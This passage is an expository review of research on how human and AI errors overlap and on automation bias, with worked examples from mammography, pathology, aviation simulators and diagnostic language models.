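Overlap between human and machine failures affects what a hospital gains from improving its software. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled breast screening in which a program marks suspicious places on a mammogram and a reader decides whether to recall the patient. The model covers only patients who have cancer. The program fails if it doesn't mark the cancer. If the reader doesn't recall the patient, the reader and the pair both fail.

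The model sorts cases into classes, such as easy and difficult, and adds up the failures across them:

P(pair fails) = sum over x of p(x) × [P(human fails given machine succeeds, x) + P(machine fails, x) × t(x)]

Here x is a class of cases and p(x) is the share of cases in that class. The term t(x) is the reader's failure rate in that class when the machine fails, minus the reader's failure rate in that class when the machine succeeds. A value of 0 means the reader does equally well either way, and a value of 1 means the reader is right exactly when the machine is right.

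Strigini and colleagues illustrate the formula with invented numbers, whose orders of magnitude they describe as realistic:

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in the field | 90% | 10% |
| Machine misses | 7% | 41% |
| Reader misses when the machine succeeds | 14% | 40% |
| Reader misses when the machine fails | 18% | 90% |
| t(x) | 0.04 | 0.50 |

For easy cases, the pair's failure rate is 0.14 + 0.07 × 0.04, or about 0.143. For difficult cases it is 0.40 + 0.41 × 0.50, or 0.605. With 90% easy cases and 10% difficult ones, the overall failure rate is 0.189.

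Suppose the designers can cut the machine's misses to a tenth on either the easy cases or the difficult ones, but not both. Improving it on the easy cases lowers the pair's failure rate only from 0.189 to 0.187, while improving it on the difficult cases lowers the rate to 0.171. The easy cases are nine times as common, but readers do almost as well on them when the machine fails as when it succeeds.

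A buyer who tested only the machines, without readers, would choose the improvement that helps readers less. The original machine misses 10.4% of all cancers. Improving it on easy cases lowers that to 4.7%, while improving it on difficult cases lowers it only to 6.7%.

Even with a perfect machine, the pair would miss 16.6% of cancers, because readers sometimes dismiss a cancer that the machine has marked. Multiplying the machine's average miss rate by the average of t(x) gives a predicted failure rate of 17.5% for the pair. This is 1.4 percentage points too low, because the machine fails most on the cases where its failure matters most.

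The formula doesn't show why readers do worse when the machine fails. Strigini and colleagues caution that t(x) may be high because the same cases are hard for both, rather than because the machine influences the reader. Suppose half of the cancers in a class are clear and half are faint. The reader and the machine each miss 10% of the clear ones and 90% of the faint ones, and the reader never looks at the machine's marks. Most of the machine's failures are then faint cancers, so the reader misses 82% of the cancers the machine missed and 18% of those it found, which gives a t(x) of 0.64 even though the machine had no influence.

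If that were the explanation, a better machine would not help the reader. To tell the difference, researchers need to collect the readers' unaided judgments, or show some readers a correct mark and others no mark on the same image. Missing marks can also have a real influence by changing how a reader searches an image.

The model is also limited because t(x) may change when the machine does. Readers who notice that the machine has improved might pay less attention. Strigini and colleagues think small improvements may go unnoticed in screening, where fewer than 1% of patients have cancer and readers seldom see the machine miss a case.

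### Counting the same evidence twice

People can also misread agreement between a person and an AI. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. Based on one flag alone, a patient has a 6.5% chance of having the disease. If both flag the patient using separate evidence, the chance rises to 83.1%.

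But suppose both flags come from the same shadow on the X-ray, read in the same way. The AI's flag then adds nothing, and the chance of disease is still 6.5%. A doctor who treats the AI's flag as independent confirmation, a mistake called correlation neglect, will be far too confident.

Amin and colleagues built a model to find out when correlation neglect makes advice harmful. A person wants to estimate an unknown number, and the person and the machine each average a set of clues drawn from a common pool. The model describes how reliable a source is by its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of its error. A source with a precision of 4 typically has errors half as large as one with a precision of 1. The person knows how precise each source is but combines them as if they had no clues in common. The average squared error, or loss, is then:

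loss = 1/T + 2 × lambda × tau_A / T²

- tau_0 is the precision of the prior, which is what the person knows before seeing any clues.
- tau_H is the precision of the person's own clues.
- tau_A is the precision of the machine's estimate.
- T is the total, tau_0 + tau_H + tau_A.
- lambda is the information overlap, the fraction of the machine's clues that the person already has.

If the person and the machine share no clues, lambda is zero and the loss is 1/T. The rest of the formula is the extra loss from overlap, which arises because the machine adds less new information and the person counts the shared clues twice. A person working alone has a loss of 1/(tau_0 + tau_H).

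If the prior precision is 1, the human precision is 4 and the machine precision is 1, the person's loss without advice is 1/5, or 0.200. With advice, T is 6 and the loss is 1/6 + lambda/18. This exceeds 0.200 when lambda is above 0.6, and the person would then do better without the machine. The table compares this person with one who allows for the overlap correctly.

| Overlap (lambda) | Loss if the person ignores the overlap | Loss if the person allows for it | Loss without advice |
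|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.200 |
| 0.3 | 0.183 | 0.182 | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.200 |
| 0.8 | 0.211 | 0.198 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.200 |

Someone who allows for the overlap never does worse by seeing the machine's advice, though the advice may add nothing. At an overlap of 0.6, the advice still adds new information, but double counting the shared part exactly cancels the benefit.

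A more precise machine can make up for the double counting. In general, advice helps a person with correlation neglect when tau_A is greater than (tau_0 + tau_H) × (2 × lambda − 1). This is true of any machine, however weak, if less than half of its clues overlap with the person's. At an overlap of 0.8, the machine in the example would need a precision above 3 to help. At an overlap above 0.9, no machine would let the pair beat both the person alone and the machine alone, because any machine precise enough to help the person would do better without them.

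Amin and colleagues argue that the overlap stays roughly constant as machines learn more. If a better machine takes in more clues at random from the same pool, it picks up clues that people use and clues that they don't in the same proportion as before. The overlap changes only if the machine gets a new kind of data, such as readings from another sensor, or if people start looking at different things. This argument assumes that the machine picks up clues at random. Developers could instead train it specifically to predict what people miss, as Amin and colleagues recommend.

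Information overlap produces the error correlations that researchers measure, but the two are different quantities. In the worked example, an overlap of 0.6 gives an error correlation of only 0.3. When the person is much more precise than the machine, the two may therefore share a lot of evidence even though their errors are only modestly correlated.

Knowing that errors overlap may not be enough if the person doesn't know how good the machine is, which is common when models change often. Byun and Wilder studied a cautious person who uses advice only if it is sure to help at every level of machine quality they consider plausible. If the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, this person can always gain from a machine known to be at least somewhat informative. If the errors are positively correlated, the machine's lowest plausible quality has to be high enough to outweigh the overlap,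 and it has to be higher when the person's own judgment is better. In one simulation with a correlation of 0.8, advice helped only when the person's judgment was noisier than the machine's.

Byun and Wilder also tried to reduce the overlap by changing the language models' instructions, for example by telling the models to reason against the obvious answer. Only one of 12 combinations of instruction and task turned a positive correlation negative. This was the contrarian instruction on the social science experiments, where the correlation fell from 0.22 to −0.34. The model's forecasts became less accurate, with the squared error rising from 0.0285 to 0.0351, but combining them with the human forecasts gave a slightly better result than before (0.00490 instead of 0.00510).

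### What radiologists did with the AI's probabilities

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that experts neglect overlap. In the study, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from past patients. Besides the X-ray, they saw the AI's probability for each possible disease, the patient's clinical history, both or neither, depending on the experimental condition. The history included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Five experienced chest radiologists provided the standard for judging the answers.

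The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, but seeing its predictions did not improve their accuracy on average. Participants moved their own probabilities towards the AI's, and their accuracy improved when the AI was highly confident and got worse when it was uncertain. Clinical history did improve accuracy, which suggests that it contained information the AI lacked.

Agarwal and colleagues considered two explanations. Radiologists might give the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own reading, or they might treat the two as independent even though both come from the same X-ray. In their model, giving the AI too little weight wastes some of its information but can't make a radiologist worse than working alone. The cases where advice did harm therefore suggest that radiologists neglected the dependence. The model that best fitted the radiologists' answers included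 both mistakes.

This only partly supports the account by Amin and colleagues. Their formula assumes that people know how precise the machine is and weigh it accordingly, but these radiologists did not. Agarwal and colleagues also inferred the neglect from a pattern in the radiologists' probabilities rather than observing how they reasoned. Differences in skill can't account for the results, because in part of the experiment the same radiologists read the same patients with and without the AI, at least two weeks apart. The AI was an image classifier published in 2019, and a newer one might overlap more or less with radiologists.

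Because the radiologists combined information this way, the best policy in the study was usually to let either the radiologist or the AI decide a case alone. If they had combined it correctly, letting the radiologist decide after seeing the AI's prediction would have been best for many more patients.

### When assistance makes people's errors more like the machine's

Human and machine errors can overlap more once people and machines work together, and the machine may conform to the person rather than the reverse. Amoei and colleagues describe an analysis by Everett and colleagues of 58 cases from a randomised trial. The language model gave all of the clinician's listed diagnoses in 48% of cases when it answered after the clinician, compared with 3% when it answered first.

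Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, measured the change in people on a much larger scale. Their 416 raters judged 3,957 items with known answers, from factual questions to reasoning. The human answer to each item was the most common one among three raters. Unaided, people were right on 62.5% of the items, and the language model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%.

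Sonnet's errors had a correlation of 0.41 with people's errors and 0.60 with those of another model, Gemini. People were therefore more useful partners for Sonnet than their accuracy suggests. Although Gemini was more accurate overall, people corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did in seven of the eight sets of items.

To measure how much a pair could gain, Shi and colleagues calculated the accuracy of a perfect chooser, which picks the right answer whenever either the person or the machine has given it. Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, and people were right and Sonnet wrong on another 12.7%, so a perfect chooser would score 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only 13%, so the overlap in errors lowered the perfect chooser's accuracy by about nine percentage points.

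The ceiling overstates what is achievable because it counts lucky guesses. On yes-or-no questions, a coin toss would be right on about half of the items that a model got wrong. If the model is right 65.3% of the time, someone who always chose correctly between its answer and the coin's would be right about 83% of the time, which is higher than with the real raters. Nobody could do this in practice, because nothing about the coin shows when it is right. A low correlation between the person's errors and the model's is valuable only when the person's different answers reflect knowledge that someone can recognise.

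Shi and colleagues then tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet suggested up to three answers with a short reason for each, in random order and without showing its confidence. In the other, Gemini split each item into smaller questions and filled in the answers it was confident about, leaving the rest to the rater. Overall accuracy changed little, from 62.5% to 61.7% with Sonnet's suggestions and to 64.5% with Gemini's smaller questions. But accuracy shifted a lot when the items were divided by whether the model was right.

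| Human accuracy | Unaided | Assisted |
|---|---|---|
| Items Sonnet got wrong (suggested answers) | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Items Gemini got wrong (smaller questions) | 36.2% | 21.8% |

On items the models got right, human accuracy rose by 7.3 percentage points with Sonnet's suggestions and 11.5 with Gemini's smaller questions, but it fell on items the models got wrong. With Sonnet's suggestions, the share of items that both the raters and the model got wrong rose from 22% to almost 28%. This lowered the accuracy of a perfect chooser, who picks the right answer whenever either has it, from 78% to about 72%.

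Part of the reason may be that the assistance left raters little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the smaller questions, so raters mostly reviewed its work. Sonnet's suggestions gave raters a choice, but they often chose wrongly. In two of the sets, when Sonnet's preferred answer was wrong and another suggestion was right, raters who picked a suggestion chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time.

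The comparison between conditions is observational, because Shi and colleagues ran the conditions as separate studies with different raters for each set of items, and their records don't show random assignment. Less capable raters in the assisted groups could explain the lower accuracy on items the models got wrong, but those raters should also have done worse on items the models got right, where accuracy rose. The assistance is therefore the more likely cause, though the size of its effect is uncertain. The researchers also judged each model by the answers it gave on its own, which sometimes differed from the advice raters saw.

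Shi and colleagues also tried a form of routing, using confidence to choose between the unchanged human and machine answers. They tested 260 combinations of items, confidence measures and pairings. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points below that of the better single source. The confidence measures were too weak to show who was right. When a right answer from Sonnet was compared with a wrong one, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right answer 73% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. For people, whose confidence was measured by agreement among the three raters, the figure was 64%.

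## Accepting a wrong recommendation

When a language model was wrong, raters in the study by Shi and colleagues were less accurate with its suggestions than without them. A drop like that is made up of many cases in which someone accepts a bad suggestion. Researchers have studied such cases since the early 1990s, mostly by giving pilots, doctors or students a recommendation that the researchers know is wrong and counting how many follow it.

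### From recommendation to decision

A recommendation gives the person a starting point. The first piece of information someone receives pulls their later judgments towards it, even if it is irrelevant. Psychologists call this anchoring. A pathologist who sees "40% tumour cells" beside a slide tends to start at 40 and adjust from there. If the pathologist has already made an estimate, the recommendation pulls that estimate towards 40.

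A recommendation also affects which evidence the person looks at. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992) concluded in *Electronic Checklists* that pilots gather less information when a checklist encourages them to read the aircraft's condition from it instead of from the instruments. Someone given a wrong recommendation may not look at contrary evidence, may look at it and discount it, or may look at it without taking it in. In the last case, a record of where the person looked would make it seem that they had checked properly.

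*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) describes a 2017 experiment in which Lyell and colleagues had 120 final-year medical students prescribe drugs on a simulated system. In the simpler scenarios, wrong advice raised errors of commission by 65.8% compared with no advice, partly because students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

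If the person does have their own view, they have to decide whether to trust it over the machine's. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* reports why radiology residents said they revised their readings of mammograms after seeing an AI's output. When they changed a rating, they said about equally often that the AI had pointed out something they had overlooked and that they trusted it more than their first judgment. When they changed only their confidence, the main reason was trust in the AI, so the extra confidence may not have come from another look at the image.

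Finally, checking a recommendation takes effort. Disagreeing with it can also be risky, so someone may follow a recommendation they don't believe. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom did not consider risk-assessment software particularly reliable but preferred to use it anyway because it reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions.

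### Weight of advice

When the decision is a number, the weight of advice measures this pull. As a formula, it is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (recommendation − first estimate)

Suppose a pathologist estimates that 20% of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells, and the machine's estimate is 40%. A final estimate of 30% gives the advice a weight of (30 − 20) / (40 − 20) = 0.5. The weight is negative if the pathologist moves away from the advice. A final estimate of 15%, for example, gives a weight of −0.25.

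A wrong number can do harm even when a person only partly accepts it. Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, and a sample with fewer can give a false negative. If the pathologist's first estimate of 20% was right, giving the wrong number a weight of only 0.3 raises the estimate to 26%, which is enough to send an unsuitable sample for testing.

Giving advice a high weight isn't necessarily a mistake, though. If the person and the machine are equally accurate and their errors are independent, the best weight is 0.5. If the machine's errors are typically half as large as the person's, it is 0.8. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) cites typical weights of about 0.3 for advice in general, 0.45 for advice from algorithms and 0.54 for family doctors using an AI's estimates of cancer risk. None of these is obviously too high on average, but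 it is a problem when people give bad advice much the same weight as good advice.

### Engine fires and mammograms

The best-known early result comes from a simulator study by Mosier and colleagues. Shortly after take-off, the simulated aircraft hit birds, a fire warning lit up for nine seconds, and both engines lost power, the right one much more than the left. According to Jovchevski and colleagues, 75% of pilots using a faulty automated checklist followed it and shut down the wrong engine, compared with 25% of those using a paper checklist.

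These percentages come from a simulation flown by only twelve two-pilot crews, four with each of three checklists, so the comparison is between three crews out of four and one out of four. If the checklist made no difference and four of these eight crews were going to shut down the wrong engine anyway, at least three of those four would be in the automated group about 24% of the time by chance. The third checklist was also electronic but required pilots to confirm every item, and two of its four crews made the same error. The study is a reasonable source for the idea that automated checklists discourage checking, but it is too small to give a good estimate of the size of the effect.

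In the later simulator study, nearly all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message. Yet Aviation Today reports that the same pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that such a message was not enough to diagnose a fire. They thought it would be safer to leave the engine running if there were no other signs of fire.

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) produced the most striking figures in medicine. They asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks, with a suggested rating on screen. The suggestions supposedly came from an AI, but the researchers had chosen them and made 12 of 40 wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) gives the share of correct ratings:

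| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table's 60-percentage-point gap for inexperienced readers combines the harm from wrong suggestions with any help from correct ones, because the first column doesn't show how they would have done unaided. The radiologists also began with ten mammograms whose suggestions were all correct, as Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*. That gave them reason to trust the system before it started to fail. Experience with a good system can also build trust in a hospital, but here the researchers built it deliberately.

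### Nurses and a red bar

Morey, Rayo and Woods tested a much larger group, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, in a simulation of remote patient monitoring. Each participant reviewed ten patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. Participants always saw vital signs, laboratory results and demographic details. Depending on the condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

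According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), accurate AI predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%, but when the AI was most wrong, performance got worse by more than 100%. The participants' task was to show more concern for emergency patients than for others. Ordinary accuracy cannot fall by more than 100%, but the score may have measured the difference in concern, which would fall that far if the AI led participants to worry more about the stable patients.

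This experiment improves on the mammogram study by including a baseline group that worked without AI and by varying how wrong the predictions were. The AI's notes made little difference even when they did not support its prediction, because participants gave more weight to the prediction itself, which was shown as a solid red bar. However, most participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show whether qualified staff would be better at resisting wrong predictions.

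### Mistakes a real system makes

Researchers can plant errors on cases that people would otherwise get right, whereas a real system's errors often overlap with people's own.

The difference is clear in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), where pathologists diagnosed cases with and without a working model. The model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings (2.3%), compared with 30% of the suggestions in the mammogram study. Those 120 readings ended as follows:

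| Final diagnosis when the model was wrong | Readings |
|---|---|
| Matched the model's error, and the pathologist was already wrong unaided | 81 |
| Matched the model's error, but the pathologist was right unaided | 12 |
| Correct | 26 |
| Wrong in some other way | 1 |

By the broad measure, pathologists accepted the wrong answer in 93 of 120 readings (78%), about as often as the inexperienced radiologists failed on wrong suggestions. But the model turned a right answer into a wrong one in only 12 readings. Since the pathologists were already wrong in at least 81, they had at most 39 right answers to lose, so those 12 were still at least 31% of them. Over the whole study, pathologists went from wrong to right in 477 readings and lost accuracy in 32.

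A high rate of planted errors also makes the total harm look larger. If wrong advice lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points in the cases where it appears, and 30% of advice is wrong, overall accuracy falls by 18 points. If only 2.3% is wrong and people react the same way, it falls by 1.4 points. But people may react differently when errors are rare. People who see an error in every third case have a good chance to learn caution, so experiments with many planted errors could understate how readily people accept a rare one.

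Rosbach and colleagues also used a working system. They asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, and to do so again two weeks later with the AI's estimate on screen. The AI was very accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest, partly because some came from datasets unlike the one the researchers had trained it on.

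The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of the 25% threshold for DNA sequencing. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts crossed that threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected an error in 29 cases and replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one in 38 (7%, the study's headline rate). By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good. The AI still reduced the average error from about 14 percentage points to about 12, but it caused mistakes near the threshold that matters for treatment.

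The 7% is a share of all decisions, so it can't be compared with the 78% for lung diagnoses. It may also include changes that came simply from estimating the same image twice, since no control group made both estimates without AI advice.

The same problem affects the study's evidence for anchoring. A statistical model of the final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to the expert's first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's figure, which Rosbach and colleagues interpret as a moderate pull towards the AI. But an expert who ignored the AI and looked again could produce a similar pattern, because the AI's figure and the expert's second look both depend on the true number of tumour cells. The lower average error suggests that the AI had some influence, but 0.44 probably overstates it.

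### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give a doctor a wrong diagnosis during a consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listened to the conversation and displayed possible diagnoses, questions to ask and examinations to consider. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, whose cases were deliberately difficult. The researchers randomly assigned each consultation to have the assistant or not.

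Doctors could give up to three diagnoses, and these included the correct one in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. To study over-reliance, the researchers also ran the assistant during the unassisted consultations, hidden from the doctors, and measured how often doctors made the assistant's mistakes on their own.

In consultations where the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched the error 55.8% of the time when the suggestion was visible and 38.8% of the time when it was hidden. About 70% of the matches in the assisted consultations would probably have happened without the doctor seeing the suggestion. The 17-percentage-point difference is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.89 to 5.19, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight reduction in the odds of a match to a roughly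 fivefold increase.

The study probably overstates the assistant's overall benefit, because the unassisted doctors could not look anything up, although they could in a real clinic, and because at least one author is affiliated with Medsys AI, the company that makes the assistant.

Training doctors about AI doesn't seem to fully protect them from its wrong advice. Sánchez reviews a trial in which a model's errors still misled physicians trained in AI literacy, but notes that most of the evidence of harm, including this trial, comes from studies that are smaller or limited by their design. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from language models helped less experienced doctors identify rare blood diseases. Biased lists removed much of that gain, and having the models reason further did not restore it.

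### Time pressure and experience

Evidence is mixed on whether time pressure makes people more likely to accept a wrong recommendation. We would expect it to, because people in a hurry have less time to check. Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied on automation more when they had to hurry, and others in which they relied on it less.

In their own study, the experts made half of their estimates against a ten-second countdown. They gave up a right answer 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it. The resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown and 19.4 without it. With 19 cases in each group and errors that varied widely, this difference could easily be due to chance.

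A separate measure of reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 under time pressure, a statistically significant difference. This measure divides the distance the expert moved by that distance plus the distance still left to the AI's figure. Unlike the weight of advice, it ignores direction, so an expert who moves from 20% to 10%, away from the AI's figure of 40%, still scores 0.25. Hurried estimates are likely to vary more, and that alone could raise the score. A countdown is also an imperfect substitute for the pressure of a clinic, which usually comes from the number of cases waiting.

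Experience gives some protection against wrong recommendations. In the mammogram study, very experienced radiologists were right more than twice as often as inexperienced ones when the suggestion was wrong, though they still got more than half of those images wrong. Rosbach and colleagues found that reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up a four-step scale of experience, a total of 0.18 between experts with under five years of experience and those with over 15. Only two of the 28 experts had under five years, so reliance in that group is poorly measured.

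Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident in their assisted estimates relied on it more. The second result is hard to interpret because confidence may lead people to accept the AI's advice or may come from agreeing with it.

Experienced people also have less to gain from good advice. The specialists in the study of rare blood diseases did not improve with the language models' help. In surgery, an aid may even hinder experts. *AI‐Assisted Recognition of Actual Ureteral and Pancreatic Injuries in Laparoscopic Colorectal Surgery* randomly assigned surgeons to watch videos of operations with or without AI overlays. Among surgeons with an endoscopic skill certificate, 70.4% of those who watched one video with the overlay recognised the injury, compared with 84.6% of those who watched it without. The difference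 was not statistically significant, and the idea that overlays disrupt how experienced surgeons search remains speculative.

### Is it a bias?

Accepting a wrong recommendation is an error, but it can still result from a sensible policy if the machine is usually right and checking is expensive. Checking pays only when:

p × q × L > c

- p is the probability that the recommendation is wrong.
- q is the probability that a check would catch the error.
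- L is the cost of accepting a wrong recommendation.
- c is the cost of the check.

Suppose a machine is wrong once in 50 cases, and a two-minute check catches 80% of its errors. Catching one error then takes an average of 2 / (0.02 × 0.8) = 125 minutes of checking, so the check is worthwhile only if preventing an error is worth more than that time. It clearly is for a cancer diagnosis or an arrest, but not for a film recommendation. In the arrest of Angela Lipps, comparing her with the woman on the surveillance video would have taken minutes.

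Visible evidence against a recommendation strengthens the case for checking it. Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of the cases the machine gets wrong and 5% of those it gets right. Once the person sees the sign, the probability of an error rises from the overall rate of 2% to about 20%, and the check is worthwhile if an error would lose more than about 13 minutes.

By this standard, the students in the cockpit experiment are hard to defend, because they followed wrong recommendations that contradicted instruments they knew to be accurate. In a second experiment, Skitka told some students that they could check the aid's recommendations and others that they must. Those who were told they could check followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong recommendations, and those who were told they must followed 3.31, but the difference was not reliable.

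The students' mistakes are partly understandable, because they had to divide their attention with a steering task and faced no penalty for errors. In the first experiment, students who thought the aid gave more faulty recommendations followed fewer of the faulty ones (a correlation of −0.44). This is consistent with students adjusting their reliance to how good they thought the aid was, but it could also arise because those who caught more faulty recommendations, and so followed fewer, were aware of more of them when judging how many there had been.

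Jovchevski and colleagues propose defining automation bias by what the person did with the contrary evidence. In weak automation bias, which they regard as negligence, the person follows the machine without consulting readily accessible evidence. In strong automation bias, which they regard as unwarranted deference, the person attends to the evidence but follows the machine anyway, treating its judgment as more authoritative than their own.

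They count evidence as accessible if someone with the expertise for the job could recognise it as contradictory by making the effort. Evidence that would take unreasonably long to consult doesn't count, so they don't call it automation bias when an organisation leaves people no time to check. Their example is Lavender, a system the Israeli military used in Gaza to propose targets, where analysts reportedly spent only a few seconds on some names. They attribute the killings that resulted from its errors to wrongful use or malicious misuse of the system, not to automation bias. They also accept that deference can be rational when a machine is much better than people at something people can't verify.

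The strong form is the controversial one, because sceptics can argue that people who abandon their own judgment were unsure of it and sensibly preferred a machine with a good record. Jovchevski and colleagues reply with the example of a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is creditworthy. The software rates the applicant as high-risk, and the officer defers to it because it has usually been right, despite knowing that its data contain too few people with such incomes. They argue that low confidence doesn't excuse this, because the officer had a specific reason to distrust the software in this case.

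The example is persuasive, but the main experimental illustration that Jovchevski and colleagues use is weaker. They treat the 38 right answers that pathologists gave up in the study by Rosbach and colleagues as strong automation bias. The pathologists had made their first estimates two weeks earlier, a gap Rosbach and colleagues chose to reduce the first round's effect on the second. Nothing shows that the pathologists had their earlier judgment in mind when they followed the AI. Jovchevski and colleagues also rely on hindsight, because they use the outcome to decide whether trust was excessive.

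A 2024 experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues fits the strong form better. Participants saw another player's past choices and judged how likely that player was to cooperate. Among those who thought cooperation very unlikely, 6% chose to cooperate when they received no advice, compared with 44% when they received advice to cooperate that was labelled as coming from an AI. The same kind of advice from a supposed human expert had no significant effect. These participants had seen the evidence and formed a view just before they received the advice.

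It is less clear whether people defer more to machines than to other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans wrote all the advice, but some of it was labeled as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made participants significantly less accurate under either label. In that setting, replacing the AI with a colleague would not have solved the problem.

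## Missing what the machine did not flag

The absence of an alert is also a form of advice. If a mammography program marks most cancers, a mammogram it leaves unmarked is less likely to show one, and a radiologist who knows this will find that reassuring. *MDEF-AI*, a proposed framework for evaluating clinical AI, calls this tendency "AI omission trust". Clinicians have to respond to an alert in some way, but without one they have nothing to evaluate or reject. *MDEF-AI* also predicts that better software will make the problem worse, because the more clinicians trust it to detect disease, the more reassured they will be when it raises no alert.

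### Compliance and reliance

*Why Are People's Decisions Sometimes Worse with Computer Support?* (Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues, 2009) uses Meyer's distinction between compliance and reliance, which comes from research on warning systems. Compliance means acting because a warning appears. Reliance means not acting because no warning appears, so someone who would have done nothing anyway isn't relying on the machine. Reliance usually has a broader meaning in experiments with AI advice, where people can rely on any recommendation. Too much compliance leads to errors of commission, and too much reliance to errors of omission.

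### Where the designer sets the threshold

Alerting software typically gives each case a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more real problems but produces more false alarms. The table shows two settings of an invented program that reads 10,000 mammograms, of which 100 (1%) show cancer.

| | Low threshold | High threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers marked | 90 of 100 | 70 of 100 |
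| Healthy mammograms marked | 3,960 of 9,900 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Chance of cancer if marked | 1 in 45 | 1 in 8 |
| Chance of cancer if unmarked | 1 in 595 | 1 in 315 |

Lowering the threshold makes a mark weaker evidence of cancer and the absence of a mark stronger evidence that there is none. So a designer who lowers it to catch 20 more cancers also gives readers a reason to dismiss marks and to search unmarked images less carefully.

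Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tested two alert thresholds in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*. Participants flew a simulated drone while an aid monitored its systems. Two groups had aids that were 60% reliable, but one aid had a low threshold and gave false alerts, while the other had a high threshold and missed failures. The results were consistent with the distinction between compliance and reliance.

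People notice a false alarm more easily than a missed one, which complicates such experiments. Jackson, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors*, therefore made the two kinds of error equally noticeable. Their 68 participants monitored simulated drones with a collision-avoidance aid that tended either to miss conflicts or to give false alarms. Both kinds of error lowered trust by a similar amount, so asking participants only about trust would not have revealed that the errors changed behaviour in opposite ways. Participants complied more with the aid that tended to miss conflicts, and relied more on the aid that tended to give false alarms.

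Distrust can also spread to other machines. In *Exploring System Wide Trust and Dependency Behavior Within an Aviation Environment* (Jackson, 2026), the presence of an unreliable drone made people trust and use a perfectly reliable one less.

### Alert fatigue

When false alarms are frequent, people start to ignore real ones. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and hospital staff know it as alert fatigue. Early mammography software was especially likely to cause it. One study of such a program found an average of about two marks per case. Because cancer is rare in screening, nearly all marks in routine use would be false. Alberdi and colleagues describe how a correct mark among many obviously false ones can lose its value, because the reader concludes that the marks on that image are meaningless.

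Airlines deal with the problem by requiring pilots to treat every message from the collision-avoidance system as genuine. This keeps compliance high, but each false message takes up the pilot's attention. Radiologists can dismiss a mark, but they still spend time working out why it is there.

Readers still dismiss correct marks from current software. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports 45 cancers missed by second readers, 13 of which the AI had correctly flagged. The first reader had also missed the other 32. These counts don't show whether earlier false marks had made the second readers sceptical, or whether they would have found any of the 32 without a first reader.

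### Three routes to a missed cancer

Alberdi and colleagues propose three ways marking software can make people miss something they would have found alone. They base these on their own work in breast screening and on earlier research.

The first is reduced search, where the reader doesn't finish looking at the image. Readers may have learned that unmarked areas rarely contain cancer, or they may have used up their time and attention on false marks. In the second case they aren't following the software, and they may miss even a cancer that it marked correctly.

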